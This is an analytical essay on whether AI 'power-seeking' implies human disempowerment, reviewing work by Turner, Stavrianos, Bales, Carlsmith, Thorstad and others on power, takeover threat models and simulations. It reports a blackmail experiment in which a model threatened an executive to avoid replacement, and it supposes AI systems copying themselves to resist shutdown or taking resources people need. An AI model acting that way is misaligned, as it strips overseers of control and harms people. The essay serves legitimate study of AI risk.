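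Each friend also has power over the others in Dahl's sense, since any of them could get the rest to agree to anchovies by suggesting it. But none of them has power despite resistance. If one friend insisted on anchovies and another refused to eat at a table with anchovies on it, they could not both succeed. The friends can all have absolute power only because none of them uses it against another. Tarsney thinks that when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can get the outcome it wants only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves the exact conditions for others to work out.

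Suppose Ana and Ben share an office with one light. Each morning, each of them independently wants it on or off, with equal probability. Whoever controls the switch always gets their way, and the other gets theirs half the time, when the two happen to want the same thing.

| Arrangement | Ana gets her way | Ben gets his way |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty timer sets the light at random | 50% | 50% |
| Ben controls the switch | 50% | 100% |
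| Ana controls the switch | 100% | 50% |
| Each has a separate lamp and switch | 100% | 100% |

If Ana takes the switch from Ben, she gains exactly as much as he loses. His remaining 50 percent chance of getting what he wants is luck, like that of Turner and colleagues' agent with only one door, so he has lost all his control. Separate lamps remove the rivalry, provided neither minds the other's lamp. If the glare from Ana's lamp stops Ben from reading his screen, they both have a stake in the same lamp again, however many switches they have.

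The faulty timer is a more surprising case. If Ana takes control from the timer, she goes from getting her way half the time to always getting it, and Ben still gets his way half the time. She now completely controls something he cares about, but he is no worse off, because he had no control to lose and her choices go against his wishes no more often than the timer did.

Independent wishes are a special case. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same thing with probability *q*. When Ana takes over from the timer, Ben's chance of getting his way changes from 1/2 to *q*, so he gains if they usually agree and loses if they usually disagree. When she takes over from Ben, his chance falls from 1 to *q*, so he loses unless they always agree. Even then, he can no longer decide otherwise, which would matter if their wishes later diverged.

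An AI system could gain power over something that people already control, or over something that nobody controls, such as the course of a disease. In the first case, people lose control whatever the system's goals are. In the second, whether people are worse off depends on how far the system's goals conflict with theirs.

### Players who stop making mistakes

In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, with Turner as his mentor, extended the formula for a single agent's power to games in which several players act at once, each with a goal drawn at random. In words, a player's power is the best result she could expect if everyone else carried on playing as they do, averaged over the goals she might have:

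Power of player *i* = E[max over *a* of E[R_i(*a*, the others' actions)]]

The inner average is over what the other players might do, given their strategies. The player then picks the action *a* with the highest expected reward, and the outer average is over her possible goals.

In the comments on the post, Turner explains that he first thought of power as the ability to enforce one's will against the other players' best efforts, which is close to Weber's definition. He and Stavrianos instead took the other players' strategies as given, much as Tarsney takes his friends' deference as given.

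Stavrianos then looked at constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number. Chess is one if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. He proved that the players' powers always add up to at least that number, and equal it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

This follows because a player's best reply earns her at least as much as her current strategy. The players' actual rewards add up to the constant, so the rewards each could get from a best reply add up to at least the constant. The two totals are equal only if every player is already giving a best reply.

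Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so the constant is 0.

- **Both players always choose rock.** Either could win every round by switching to paper, so each has a power of 1 and the total is 2.
- **Ben starts choosing at random.** Ana can no longer expect to do better than break even, so her power falls to 0. Ben could still beat her rock every time, so his power stays at 1.
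- **Ana chooses at random too.** Ben's power also falls to 0, and the total reaches the constant.

When Ben improved his play, his own power did not change, because this measure depends only on how the others play. But Ana lost the power that his mistakes had given her. People now have some of their power over AI systems because the systems make mistakes. In a conflict, a more capable system could remove that advantage by making fewer mistakes, without taking anything else from them.

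Stavrianos concludes more broadly that in games with several players, one player's gain in power tends to come at another's expense. He calls this power-scarcity and suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take more of the opportunities open to them. The theorem supports this only for players whose interests are completely opposed, as Ana's and Ben's would be if they never wanted the same light. It assumes this opposition and does not show that it would exist between people and AI systems. The theorem also covers only single rounds in which the players act at the same time. Turner notes that it leaves out the advantage of committing first, as when a driver in a game of chicken tears off his steering wheel and forces the other driver to swerve.

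One commenter found the theorem obvious, because the better one player plays in a zero-sum game, the less the others can gain. Turner replied that it had surprised him, because he had expected the players' powers to add up to the constant however well they played.

Common-payoff games, in which everyone receives the same reward, are the opposite extreme from constant-sum games. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to the theorem, treats the two as limiting cases of a more general relationship between how well players' interests agree and how scarce power is. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards would each have as much power as if the others were doing their best to help.

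Two parties with identical rewards can still both lack power if they fail to coordinate. Two friends might both prefer the café by the river but each expect the other at the station café, so both go to the station. Neither could do better by going to the river alone, and each has less power than if the other had gone there. They have no conflict of interest and are not rivals for power.

Applying these results to trained AI systems also requires knowing what goals those systems have. On his website, Turner has added a warning to Stavrianos's post that it is a misconception to treat the reward function used in training as the system's goal. Rewards shape a system's behaviour during training, but obtaining them need not become its goal. Training two systems on opposite rewards would therefore not necessarily give them opposite goals.

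### A human and an AI in a maze

Most agents' interests lie somewhere between these extremes. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated a "human" and an "AI" with unrelated goals in a small maze. Both were simple programs. The maze had 31 cells, so the pair could be in 31 × 31 = 961 combinations of positions. Harris and Suo gave each agent many randomly chosen goals, each of which assigned a reward to every combination. They ran the experiment in three steps:

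1. The human learned the best way to act for each of its goals in an environment that did not adapt to it.
2. Harris and Suo froze the human's behaviour, and the AI learned the best way to act in response.
3. They calculated how much future reward each agent could expect, on average, from each combination of positions, and treated this as its power there.

The human had more power when the AI had fewer options. In one cell, the human's power was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction. Across all combinations of their positions, the two agents' powers were negatively correlated, so when one had more power, the other tended to have less.

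In a further test, Harris and Suo did not let the agents occupy the same cell, so one could block the other. The effect depended on how much weight the agents gave to the future.

| Agents | Correlation of their powers when they could share a cell | Correlation when they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (discount rate 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (discount rate 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

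The ban made the short-sighted agents' interests conflict less, because both now did badly when they stood next to each other and so had reason to keep apart. It made the far-sighted agents' interests conflict more, because the AI had the most power when it was positioned to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had little power then. Harris and Suo report that this advantage appeared rather abruptly as they raised the discount rate above about 0.9, though they do not show the data.

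The agents' powers conflicted even when neither could touch or block the other, probably because each agent's reward depended on where both of them stood. Like Ana and Ben with one light, the agents shared an outcome. If each had cared only about its own position and been able to walk through the other, the AI's position would not have affected the human's power. The experiment therefore shows what happens when agents with unrelated goals care about the same things, not that unrelated goals always lead to conflict.

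When the agents could share a cell, the AI's power hardly depended on the human's position. The human did worse when the AI had more options, but the AI had little to gain from restricting the human's options. When the agents could block each other, a far-sighted AI did stand to gain from restricting the human, presumably because trapping the human gave it more control over the combination of their positions, and so over its own reward.

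An earlier experiment in the series, on a grid of nine cells, tested how similar the agents' goals had to be to prevent this conflict. The correlation between the agents' powers was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated and 1 when their goals were identical. It stayed negative until the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2. The exact threshold depends on how the researchers mixed related and unrelated goals, but the result suggests that an AI indifferent to people could still be their rival for power, and that slightly similar goals might not prevent this.

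The design favours the AI, because the human can't change its behaviour once the AI has learned to exploit it. Harris and Suo chose this to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do. The human's figure therefore measures how well its existing behaviour serves it, not the best it could do by adapting. The correlations compare positions after the AI has finished learning, so they don't measure how much power the human lost when the AI became capable, which is the loss people fear.

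### Helping one person at another's cost

An AI system can also reduce one person's power while trying to increase another's. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) simulated an assistant that serves one person, the user, while another, the bystander, is nearby. They compare the assistant to a hospital robot that helps a nurse on a ward full of patients and other staff.

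Some researchers train assistants to increase a user's empowerment, the older measure based on counting options, so that the assistant does not need to guess what the user wants. Yang and colleagues trained one kind of assistant this way and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind's training objective included the bystander.

They tested both on 400 randomly generated layouts of walls and movable boxes on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of ability. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened.

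| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's options | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The users' and bystanders' goals did not have to conflict. In several of the researchers' hand-made examples, both wanted to reach the same square and could stand on it together. Conflict arose because they had to move through the same space. For instance, an assistant that could only push boxes sometimes stopped on the bystander's goal, which the bystander kept trying and failing to reach.

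Allowing the assistant to move any box did not always increase harm. When the assistant was trained to increase the user's options, this ability reduced the rate from 56 to 31 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant then had more ways to help the user and was less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident. They also suggest that the assistant in the 96 percent case treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and froze the bystander to stop them. An assistant trained to increase the user's options already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to do this. Both kinds of assistant faced the same layouts, so the difference depended on what they had learned to do.

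Under the comparison with a random assistant, a bystander can count as having lost power without losing anything they had at the start. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission. An assistant moving boxes at random would probably have freed the bystander eventually. Some of the percentages in the table may therefore include bystanders whom the assistant failed to help, as well as those whom it harmed.

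The researchers also trained the assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment, and tested this on 110 layouts. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher share than in the main experiment, so these layouts were probably not typical. In 52 percent of the 106, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. But the user collected significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues caution that their grids are far simpler than a home or a hospital, and that their bystanders do not adapt when an assistant keeps getting in their way.

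Some researchers want to make people's power the goal of more capable systems too. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI systems should increase an aggregate measure of human power without fully maximising it, and cautiously suggests that this might be safer than giving them ordinary goals. Anyone designing such a measure must decide how much weight to give each person's power. Yang and colleagues weighted the user and the bystander equally, but note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. With equal weights, a system would have no basis for choosing whether to give the office switch to Ana or to Ben, because their chances of getting their way add up to 150 percent in either case.

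## How the meaning of power changes within the risk argument

An AI system that takes over something people already control takes it from them, while one that finds a cure for a disease may take nothing from anyone. The shortest version of the argument for fearing AI systems ignores this difference. It has four lines:

1. Power helps an agent achieve nearly any goal.
2. So capable AI systems will seek power, and some will get a great deal of it.
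3. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
4. So people will lose power.

Each of the first three lines sounds plausible by itself, but Bales argues that the fourth doesn't follow from them. He describes the first as "most fundamentally a claim about power-to". Whatever a system wants, it will do better if it can do more, and this reasoning doesn't involve anyone else. The third line, however, is true only if "power" means domination. The word therefore changes meaning between the second line and the third, a mistake philosophers call equivocation.

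A defender could try to repair the argument by keeping to one meaning throughout.

| Line | If "power" means power-to | If "power" means illegitimate power-over |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Power helps with nearly any goal | True, almost by definition | Depends on whether the system needs people or has reason to fear them |
| 2. Capable AI systems will seek power | Plausible | Depends on the same thing |
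| 3. One party's gain is another's loss | False | True by definition |

Neither repair works without further evidence. If "power" means power-to, the third line is false, and if it means illegitimate power-over, the third line is true but the first no longer follows from the observation that abilities are useful. A system too capable for Bales's Goldilocks zone would have little reason to seek control over people. The right-hand column could still begin a serious argument, but its defenders would need to show that people would be useful or threatening to AI systems. Omohundro's example of a chess robot that seeks more matter and free energy is not evidence of that.

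### Carlsmith's wording

Carlsmith never asserts the third of the four lines, so it would be unfair to attribute them to him. He treats the claim that power-seeking will disempower nearly all of humanity as a separate premise, the fifth of six, and gives it its own probability. He defines power roughly as whatever helps many agents pursue many objectives, which is power-to.

He suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term. With that substitution, his fourth premise becomes "some systems will seek options in unintended ways", which sounds about as plausible as before. But the claim that "some of this options-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity" clearly needs a lot of support. The original wording needs just as much, but a reader may not notice, because it seems natural that when somebody gains power, somebody else loses it.

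Elsewhere, Carlsmith's wording encourages the confusion. In the main text, his fourth premise is that systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. In the abstract, he writes that they will "seek power over humans in high-impact ways", and Thorstad takes the same words from a version Carlsmith published in 2025. These are different claims if power over people is understood in Dahl's sense. The system that hacks into other computers to plan a better electricity supply for its favoured town is seeking power in an unintended way, but it need not make anybody do anything.

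Carlsmith probably doesn't mean "over" in Dahl's sense of getting someone to do what they would otherwise have chosen not to do. He also writes of agents gaining "power over their environment", and an environment makes no choices. His examples of unintended power-seeking include gains in power-to, such as making backup copies and getting more computing power, but also impersonating people, manipulating politics and causing people to do things for the system.

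In his account, conflict connects power to achieve goals with power over others. He describes the systems as being in an "adversarial relationship with humans who don't want them to succeed". If engineers try to switch a system off and the system acts to keep itself running, only one side can succeed. So once people try to stop a system from seeking power, there is at least one thing that only one side can control.

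This is a much smaller loss than the one in Carlsmith's fifth premise. Engineers who can't switch off one system have lost control of that system, but humanity may still control nearly everything else. Carlsmith accepts that some misaligned power-seeking would not be very dangerous. He credits a colleague with the example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise still obeys human instructions. The robot has power over that person, but it's hard to see how it would disempower humanity.

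He also writes that people could end up disempowered "relative to the power-seeking systems we've created". This is closer to Hobbes's relative measure, by which people could lose power to these systems while keeping all their present abilities. Losing power in this sense might be dangerous if the systems acted against them, but it is not yet the catastrophe in his argument.

### Hide-and-seek

Carlsmith cites an experiment by OpenAI as early evidence that AI systems discover the usefulness of resources. OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment, where they could move blocks and ramps and lock them in place. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in. The hiders then learned to take the ramp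 first and lock it in their room.

In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders had no direct use for the ramp. They took it to keep it from the seekers, so their gain in power was the seekers' loss. Carlsmith remarks that a similar dynamic could be relevant to conflicts between people and AI systems. But in the experiment it resulted from the rules, which rewarded one team for seeing and the other for not being seen. If the game had rewarded both teams for building a tower, the same agents might have learned to share the blocks. The experiment is good evidence that trained systems can learn to control useful objects without being directly rewarded for it, but it isn't evidence that people and AI systems will be on opposing teams.

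### One word in two literatures

Other writers move between the two senses of power more quickly than Carlsmith. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI risks, describes power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources. It later says that empowering AI "might come at the cost of disempowering humans". The word "might" keeps this from being a fallacy, since empowering AI could disempower humans. But readers can't tell from the definition how likely that is.

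Some of the confusion may arise because different groups of researchers use the word "power" differently. According to *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a philosophical chapter about AI and power, most scholars who stress the importance of thinking about the two together have power-over in mind. A reader used to their work could easily take the claim that AI systems "will seek power" as a prediction that machines will try to rule people. Power-over itself has more than one meaning in that literature. In one of the chapter's examples, Alice exercises power over Bob by breaking his arm, although she doesn't get him to do anything.

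### What the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues open their paper with an example from Marvin Minsky, in which an AI system is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The system might reasonably turn the whole planet, along with everyone on it, into computing resources. It seeks only power-to, but its success would still kill everybody. However, the example also assumes that the system is able to convert the planet, that its goal gives no weight to the inhabitants, and that they can't stop it. The paper's theorems don't establish any of these assumptions.

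At the end of the paper, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". The conjecture is close to the third line of the simple argument, although it concerns only one way of gaining power, and they acknowledge that they have not proved it.

The formula for power shows why the theorems can't prove the conjecture. An agent that can choose among three doors with random rewards has a power of 0.75, and one with nine doors has 0.9. Suppose an agent with three doors gains six more, either by building them or by taking them from a neighbour who had nine. Its own power rises to 0.9 in both cases. The neighbour's power stays at 0.9 if the agent built the doors but falls to 0.75 if it took them. To support the conjecture, one would have to show that optimal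 agents in a world like ours usually get their extra doors from their neighbours.

Thorstad describes an environment in which an agent could have a great deal of power by this formula and still be unable to affect anybody. He starts from one of Turner and colleagues' examples, in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut itself down, and replaces shutdown with a place he calls Dreamland. Dreamland is a large network of states, all of them harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems favour it over either room, just as they favoured either room over shutdown in the original example. An agent that entered Dreamland would therefore be seeking power in Turner and colleagues' sense.

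Thorstad uses this example to pose a dilemma. If AI systems would go to Dreamland, developers could make them harmless by offering them one. If the systems would instead notice that its states are all much the same, and treat it like being switched off, then we can learn little from the number of states an agent can reach about whether it will resist shutdown. A defender could answer that people mostly give AI systems goals in the outside world, such as keeping a town supplied with electricity, and that neither Dreamland nor shutdown would help with those. This seems right, but it relies on knowing something about the systems' goals, and much of the theorems' appeal was that they seemed to require little such knowledge.

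Thorstad also points out that the results about avoiding shutdown belong to a later stage of the argument. They help explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already disempowering them, but not why it would start to do so. He cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might even reduce a system's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

### Resource control, robust plans and unknown goals

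Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, examine a version of the risk argument in which AI systems face natural pressures to pursue power "at the expense of humans". Their section "A Pun on Power" distinguishes three things "power" could mean in that argument.

Resource control power is the ability to allocate, withhold or otherwise control resources that matter to humanity, such as money, oxygen and lithium. It also includes the ability to direct what other agents do. The President of the United States has a lot of this power. Controlling all the iron on Earth would count, but controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not, however useful the moon was to the system that controlled it. Resource control power therefore includes power over people, but it also includes the power of an AI-run company that diverts a river away from farmers without giving them any orders.

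Goal robust power means being in a good position to achieve one's own goal even if circumstances change. If two people are taking the bus to the airport and it breaks down, the one with money for a taxi has more of this power. A chess player who controls the centre of the board has it too, because she is well placed to win whatever her opponent does next.

Goal-agnostic power means being in a position to achieve many different goals. The concept matters when an observer doesn't know what an agent wants but can still expect it to get its way. This definition is close to Carlsmith's and to Turner and colleagues' formula. How much of this power an agent has depends partly on the observer, since two people with different ideas about the agent's likely goals may disagree.

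Levinstein and Rushing argue that we can confidently predict only that a capable system with a distant goal will seek goal robust power. But they think resource control matters most for the danger, because people would depend on a system that controlled the things they need. Whether a system would seek resource control to make its plans robust depends on its goal and its other abilities. For example, being president gives someone great control over resources, but it gets in the way of playing professional baseball or avoiding the media. They think many people would go out of their way to avoid the presidency, though most would accept an easy $10 million.

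Levinstein and Rushing give the example of an AI system that calculates the digits of pi and can use computer chips to do so. They suggest that it might prefer a thriving economy that keeps producing and improving chips over seizing the factories that make them, since the economy would be less fragile than a stock of factories. People might do quite well under such an arrangement. But Levinstein and Rushing also suggest that the system might fill the galaxy with hardy microorganisms engineered to calculate pi, because these could survive disasters that would destroy computers. Organisms that can survive anywhere might leave little room for others, in which case the search for a robust plan would have led to the control of resources that people need.

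The claim about goal robust power is also less informative than it looks. This power is defined relative to the agent's own goal, so saying that a capable planner will seek it is close to saying that it will plan well. Tarsney set aside this kind of power as trivial and looked for kinds that can be recognised without knowing the agent's goal. His results suggest that Levinstein and Rushing's agnosticism suits moderately powerful systems better than extremely powerful ones. For example, many people don't want to be president because the job would get in the way of other things, but an agent with nearly absolute power could keep that power and still avoid the media and play baseball.

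Levinstein and Rushing put the chance that an advanced AI system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 percent. They can imagine cases in which a system would have good reason to take over, for example if it saw people as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a raw material that people also needed. It might also kill people as a side effect, much as people kill animals when they clear land. They don't calculate this number, and their reasoning supports avoiding very high and very low estimates more than it supports 25 percent in particular. Their figure isn't directly comparable to Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 percent, because his is the probability of a whole chain of events by 2070, starting with whether such systems become possible, while theirs concerns what an advanced system would do.

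### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad finds a different gap in the argument, between what would be useful to AI systems and how far they would go to get it. He distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
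- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's thesis combines the first two claims. Thorstad observes that many later writers state only the first and then assume or argue that the second follows.

Money illustrates all three claims. It would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he pursues it in that he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But his scruples would keep him from robbing a bank for it. Very few people seek total, permanent control over humanity, and Thorstad thinks most people would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but the usefulness of money or power is evidence only for the first.

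This problem would remain even if everyone used "power" in the same sense. A system might seek power over people but want only enough to influence what one editor prints. Another might seek only the power to achieve its goals, but want so much of it that none was left for anyone else.

Thorstad's remark about world domination brings back the ambiguity, though. Total control over humanity is power-over, and his third claim doesn't mention a wish for it. A system that kept taking more land, water and energy could satisfy that claim even if it found ruling people as unappealing as he does. His wording elsewhere is better because it covers both a system that wants to rule people and one that only wants resources. He says there that the system would have to care so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power.

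How little AI systems will care about the harm of disempowering people depends on how badly misaligned they are, and misalignment can be very mild. Thorstad's example is a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. For his third claim to hold, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighed this harm. He doubts that systems with a good understanding of morality would do either. To illustrate this, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it said it would not, on moral grounds.

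The reply shows that the model could give the right reasons, but not that it would act on them. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the same model blackmailed the executive in 15 percent of runs. This result doesn't establish the third claim either, because threatening one fictional man to avoid replacement is very different from pursuing power until humanity has none.

### A missing premise

Defenders of the argument can reply that it is missing a premise rather than committing a fallacy. Suppose someone looks out of the window and says, "It's raining, so there won't be a match." The conclusion doesn't follow from the rain alone, because people can play in the rain, but nobody would accuse her of equivocating. She probably knows that the groundsman always closes the pitch when it's wet. Similarly, someone who says that AI systems will seek power and that people will therefore lose it may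 be relying on unstated beliefs about scarce resources and conflicting goals.

Carlsmith can make this reply more easily than most. He says that his version of instrumental convergence is "not a conceptual claim, but rather an empirical claim", and he treats whether power-seeking would scale to disempowerment as a further empirical question. He also warns that someone might use a weak notion of agentic planning to argue that AI systems will have it and a stronger one to predict what they will do, a warning that would apply equally well to "power".

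Bales doesn't think his objection rules out the danger either. He proposes replacing the simple argument with one of two others, in which AI systems either come to dominate people or gain power-to in ways that leave people with less power. Both arguments rely on empirical claims, such as the claim that AI systems will acquire resources in situations where this deprives others.

Treating the third line as an empirical premise changes the estimated risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI systems will gain vast power-to. If every such gain were by definition a loss of power for people, she would have to put the chance of people losing power at 50 percent or more. If she instead thinks there is a 40 percent chance that people would lose power in that case, the chance of their losing it this way is 20 percent. Evidence that power is useful, or that AI systems seek it,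 could raise the 50 percent but would give her no reason to change the 40 percent. She would need evidence about what the systems compete with people for, and how they treat people who are in the way, to change the second number.

Bales thinks the assumptions of the most worried writers, if true, would make a fairly strong case without equivocation. Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine systems that are far more capable than people and that pursue power without limit to achieve very ambitious goals. Bales considers the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative and the matter unsettled.

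## How an AI's ability to achieve goals could disempower people

People could lose power to AI systems by having to obey them, by becoming unable to feed and house themselves, or by losing any say in civilisation's future. Bales names these losses separately because an argument for expecting one may give no reason to expect the others.

- **Domination** is being subject to another's illegitimate power-over.
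- **Incapacitation** is losing the ability to build a good day-to-day life, which includes getting food and shelter, making friends and doing things one finds meaningful.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

In Pettit's sense, one party can dominate another just by having power over them, even if it never uses that power, but Bales focuses on the harder question of whether AI systems would exercise illegitimate power over people.

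Incapacitation is the loss of the power-to that people need to live well. A translator who loses her job to a program isn't incapacitated if she can still earn a living and see her friends.

Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a species, not to individuals. A dictator who ignored everyone else's wishes would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be making the decisions. An AI system that replaced him would disenfranchise humanity, even if his subjects' lives stayed the same. Conversely, an AI-run company could incapacitate the people of one valley by driving them off their farms, while humans continued to run the country.

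Bales also links disenfranchisement to extinction. People who want humanity to survive now make many decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard. Extinction would in turn almost certainly end humanity's influence, unless AI systems kept following a plan that people had left them.

He then asks how AI systems might cause these losses, assuming for the sake of argument that they acquire great power-to and don't care about human flourishing. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. But if they did gain such power, they might want to use people's labour or stop people from interfering, or they might take resources that people need or harm people as a side effect.

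### Human labour

An AI system that can design a bridge but has no hands needs people to build the bridge. If it could make people work for it, it could achieve more of its goals, so a system that seeks power to achieve its goals may have a reason to seek power over people.

An AI could also pay people to work for it. Bales points out that employment needn't make it much harder for people to build good lives, and could make it easier. Whether a generous AI employer would dominate its staff depends on what makes power illegitimate, which is disputed, but it would not incapacitate them. It would do that only if its goal required far more work than people would willingly do. For example, an AI with the goal of building one bridge by June could let its workers go home once the bridge was finished, but an AI with the goal of building as many bridges as possible, for as long as possible, would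 always have more work for them. The second AI would also have a reason to turn the whole of civilisation towards building bridges, which would disenfranchise humanity.

Using people's labour requires power-over, because it consists in getting people to do what they otherwise would not.

### Human interference

Controlling people would protect whatever power an AI system already had to achieve its goals, because people who act freely might shut the system down or build a rival to it.

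Such protection might require very little control. Governments keep enriched uranium out of private hands, and few people's lives are worse for it. Bales suggests that an AI system might likewise need to restrict only a small number of dangerous technologies. This could still be domination, but people could go on raising children and electing parliaments. The restrictions would become severe if the system tried to rule out even a slight chance of minor interference, as it might if its ambitions were unlimited.

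A system also doesn't always need power over people to protect itself from them. It could copy itself onto computers in twenty countries, so that no engineer could switch off every copy. The engineers would then lose control of the system without doing anything differently. It could also kill everyone who might interfere, as with the engineered virus. Depending on how the system protected itself, most people could therefore lose almost nothing or lose their lives, and it wouldn't have to give orders in either case.

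Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, relies on a broader version of this premise. He argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, because people will be able to build systems capable of doing so, will build them, and will fail to align some of them. His last premise is that disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, so such systems would try. His argument doesn't equivocate as the simple argument does, because this premise is about disempowering people, not about power in general. But Dung still infers that systems would try to disempower humanity from the premise that it would be useful to them, and whether that follows depends on what else they could do instead.

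### Resources that people need

Bales treats acquiring resources, such as money, land, minerals or factories, as a typical example of how AI systems might gain power-to. Sometimes one party can acquire resources without depriving anyone. A system that invented a new way of mining copper might end up with more copper while leaving more for everybody else. But it might steal copper if theft were easier than mining. Even without theft, easily reached deposits are limited, so whatever the system mined first would no longer be available to others.

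Deprivation of this kind can happen through legal purchases. If an AI-run company outbids a hospital for electricity, the hospital goes short even though nobody has robbed or threatened it. People would usually call this ordinary competition, and they would be right as long as AI systems wanted only a little more electricity. Bales thinks that systems with modest goals would have modest needs and would leave people enough to live well, but that a great many such systems could together deprive people of what they need.

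A single AI system could disempower people if its goals were insatiable. Yudkowsky expressed the extreme form of this worry when he wrote that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Bales finds this chilling but says nobody has established that AI systems will have goals that insatiable.

An AI could disempower people by incapacitating them, without needing power over them. If it owned all the farmland, for example, people could starve without receiving any orders from it. They would also be disenfranchised if they had too little left to build a civilisation they wanted. They would be dominated only if the AI used its resources to control them, which it might have no reason to do.

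People can also be disenfranchised without suffering hardship. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons that would survive a first strike, so taking the planet would not be worth the risk. People would then live well but have no say in most of what civilisation did. Bales calls this disenfranchisement but leaves open whether it counts as disempowerment.

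Nobody controls the galaxy now, so if AI systems took control of it, people would lose only influence they would otherwise have gained later. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' bystander lost the freedom that a random assistant would have given it. Whether people's loss matters depends on what humanity would have done with the galaxy and on what the AI systems do with it. It seems a mistake to fear this outcome in the same way as one in which people can't eat.

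### Side effects

Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's observation that someone who plants trees or poisons forests changes the conditions of other people's lives as well as their own. AI systems with great power to achieve goals could change the physical world on a much larger scale and make it less habitable, even if their goals required nothing from the people in it.

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), one reader imagined AI systems that bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then cover the ocean floor with factories that build more factories, until the oceans boil and kill everyone except the people the systems bribed. Another commenter replied that he would call this violent and unlawful. The first answered that the systems could lobby legally instead of bribing anyone, and that people don't call coal companies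 violent for slowly melting the icecaps.

Avoiding harm to people would often take an AI system little effort, so even slight concern for them might be enough to prevent it. For example, a system that could build factories anywhere could build them on the Moon. But slight concern might stop a system from boiling the oceans and still allow many smaller harms that add up. People care about one another far more than slightly, and they still pollute because each person does only a little of the damage and the cheaper method is usually the dirtier one.

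The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez doubts that AI systems would use power against people. In *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, he draws on evolutionary biology, game theory and the history of encounters between groups with conflicting goals. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person, would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. The last of these is less reassuring than the other two, because most side effects come about through inattention. Brennan-Marquez accepts that AGI could cause a catastrophe incidentally, but he considers this much less likely than the peaceful outcomes.

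Harmful side effects of an AI's actions would first incapacitate people, and would then disenfranchise them if the damage were bad enough to kill people or destroy their institutions. The AI could cause this damage without having power over anyone and without seeking more power to achieve goals than it already had.

### Neither too weak nor too strong

The routes through labour and interference both require AI systems in Bales's Goldilocks zone, meaning systems that can overcome people but still have something to gain or fear from them. He considers several reasons to think systems will pass through this zone. If their abilities grow fairly smoothly, they should be at the required level at some point. Their abilities could also be uneven, so a system might be able to outwit an army but still need people to repair its pipes.

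A third reason is that, with enough AI systems, some will probably be in the zone even if others are not. Bales doesn't think this reason is strong, because the most capable systems might decide what happens to people, whatever the middling ones would prefer, and the middling ones might use other AI systems for labour because they were cheaper.

If a system did pass through the zone, people might regain their freedom once it no longer needed or feared them, especially if its goals were modest. But a system that has no use for people also has one less reason to avoid harming them, and the danger from resource acquisition and side effects keeps growing as the system becomes more capable.

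### Trade and force

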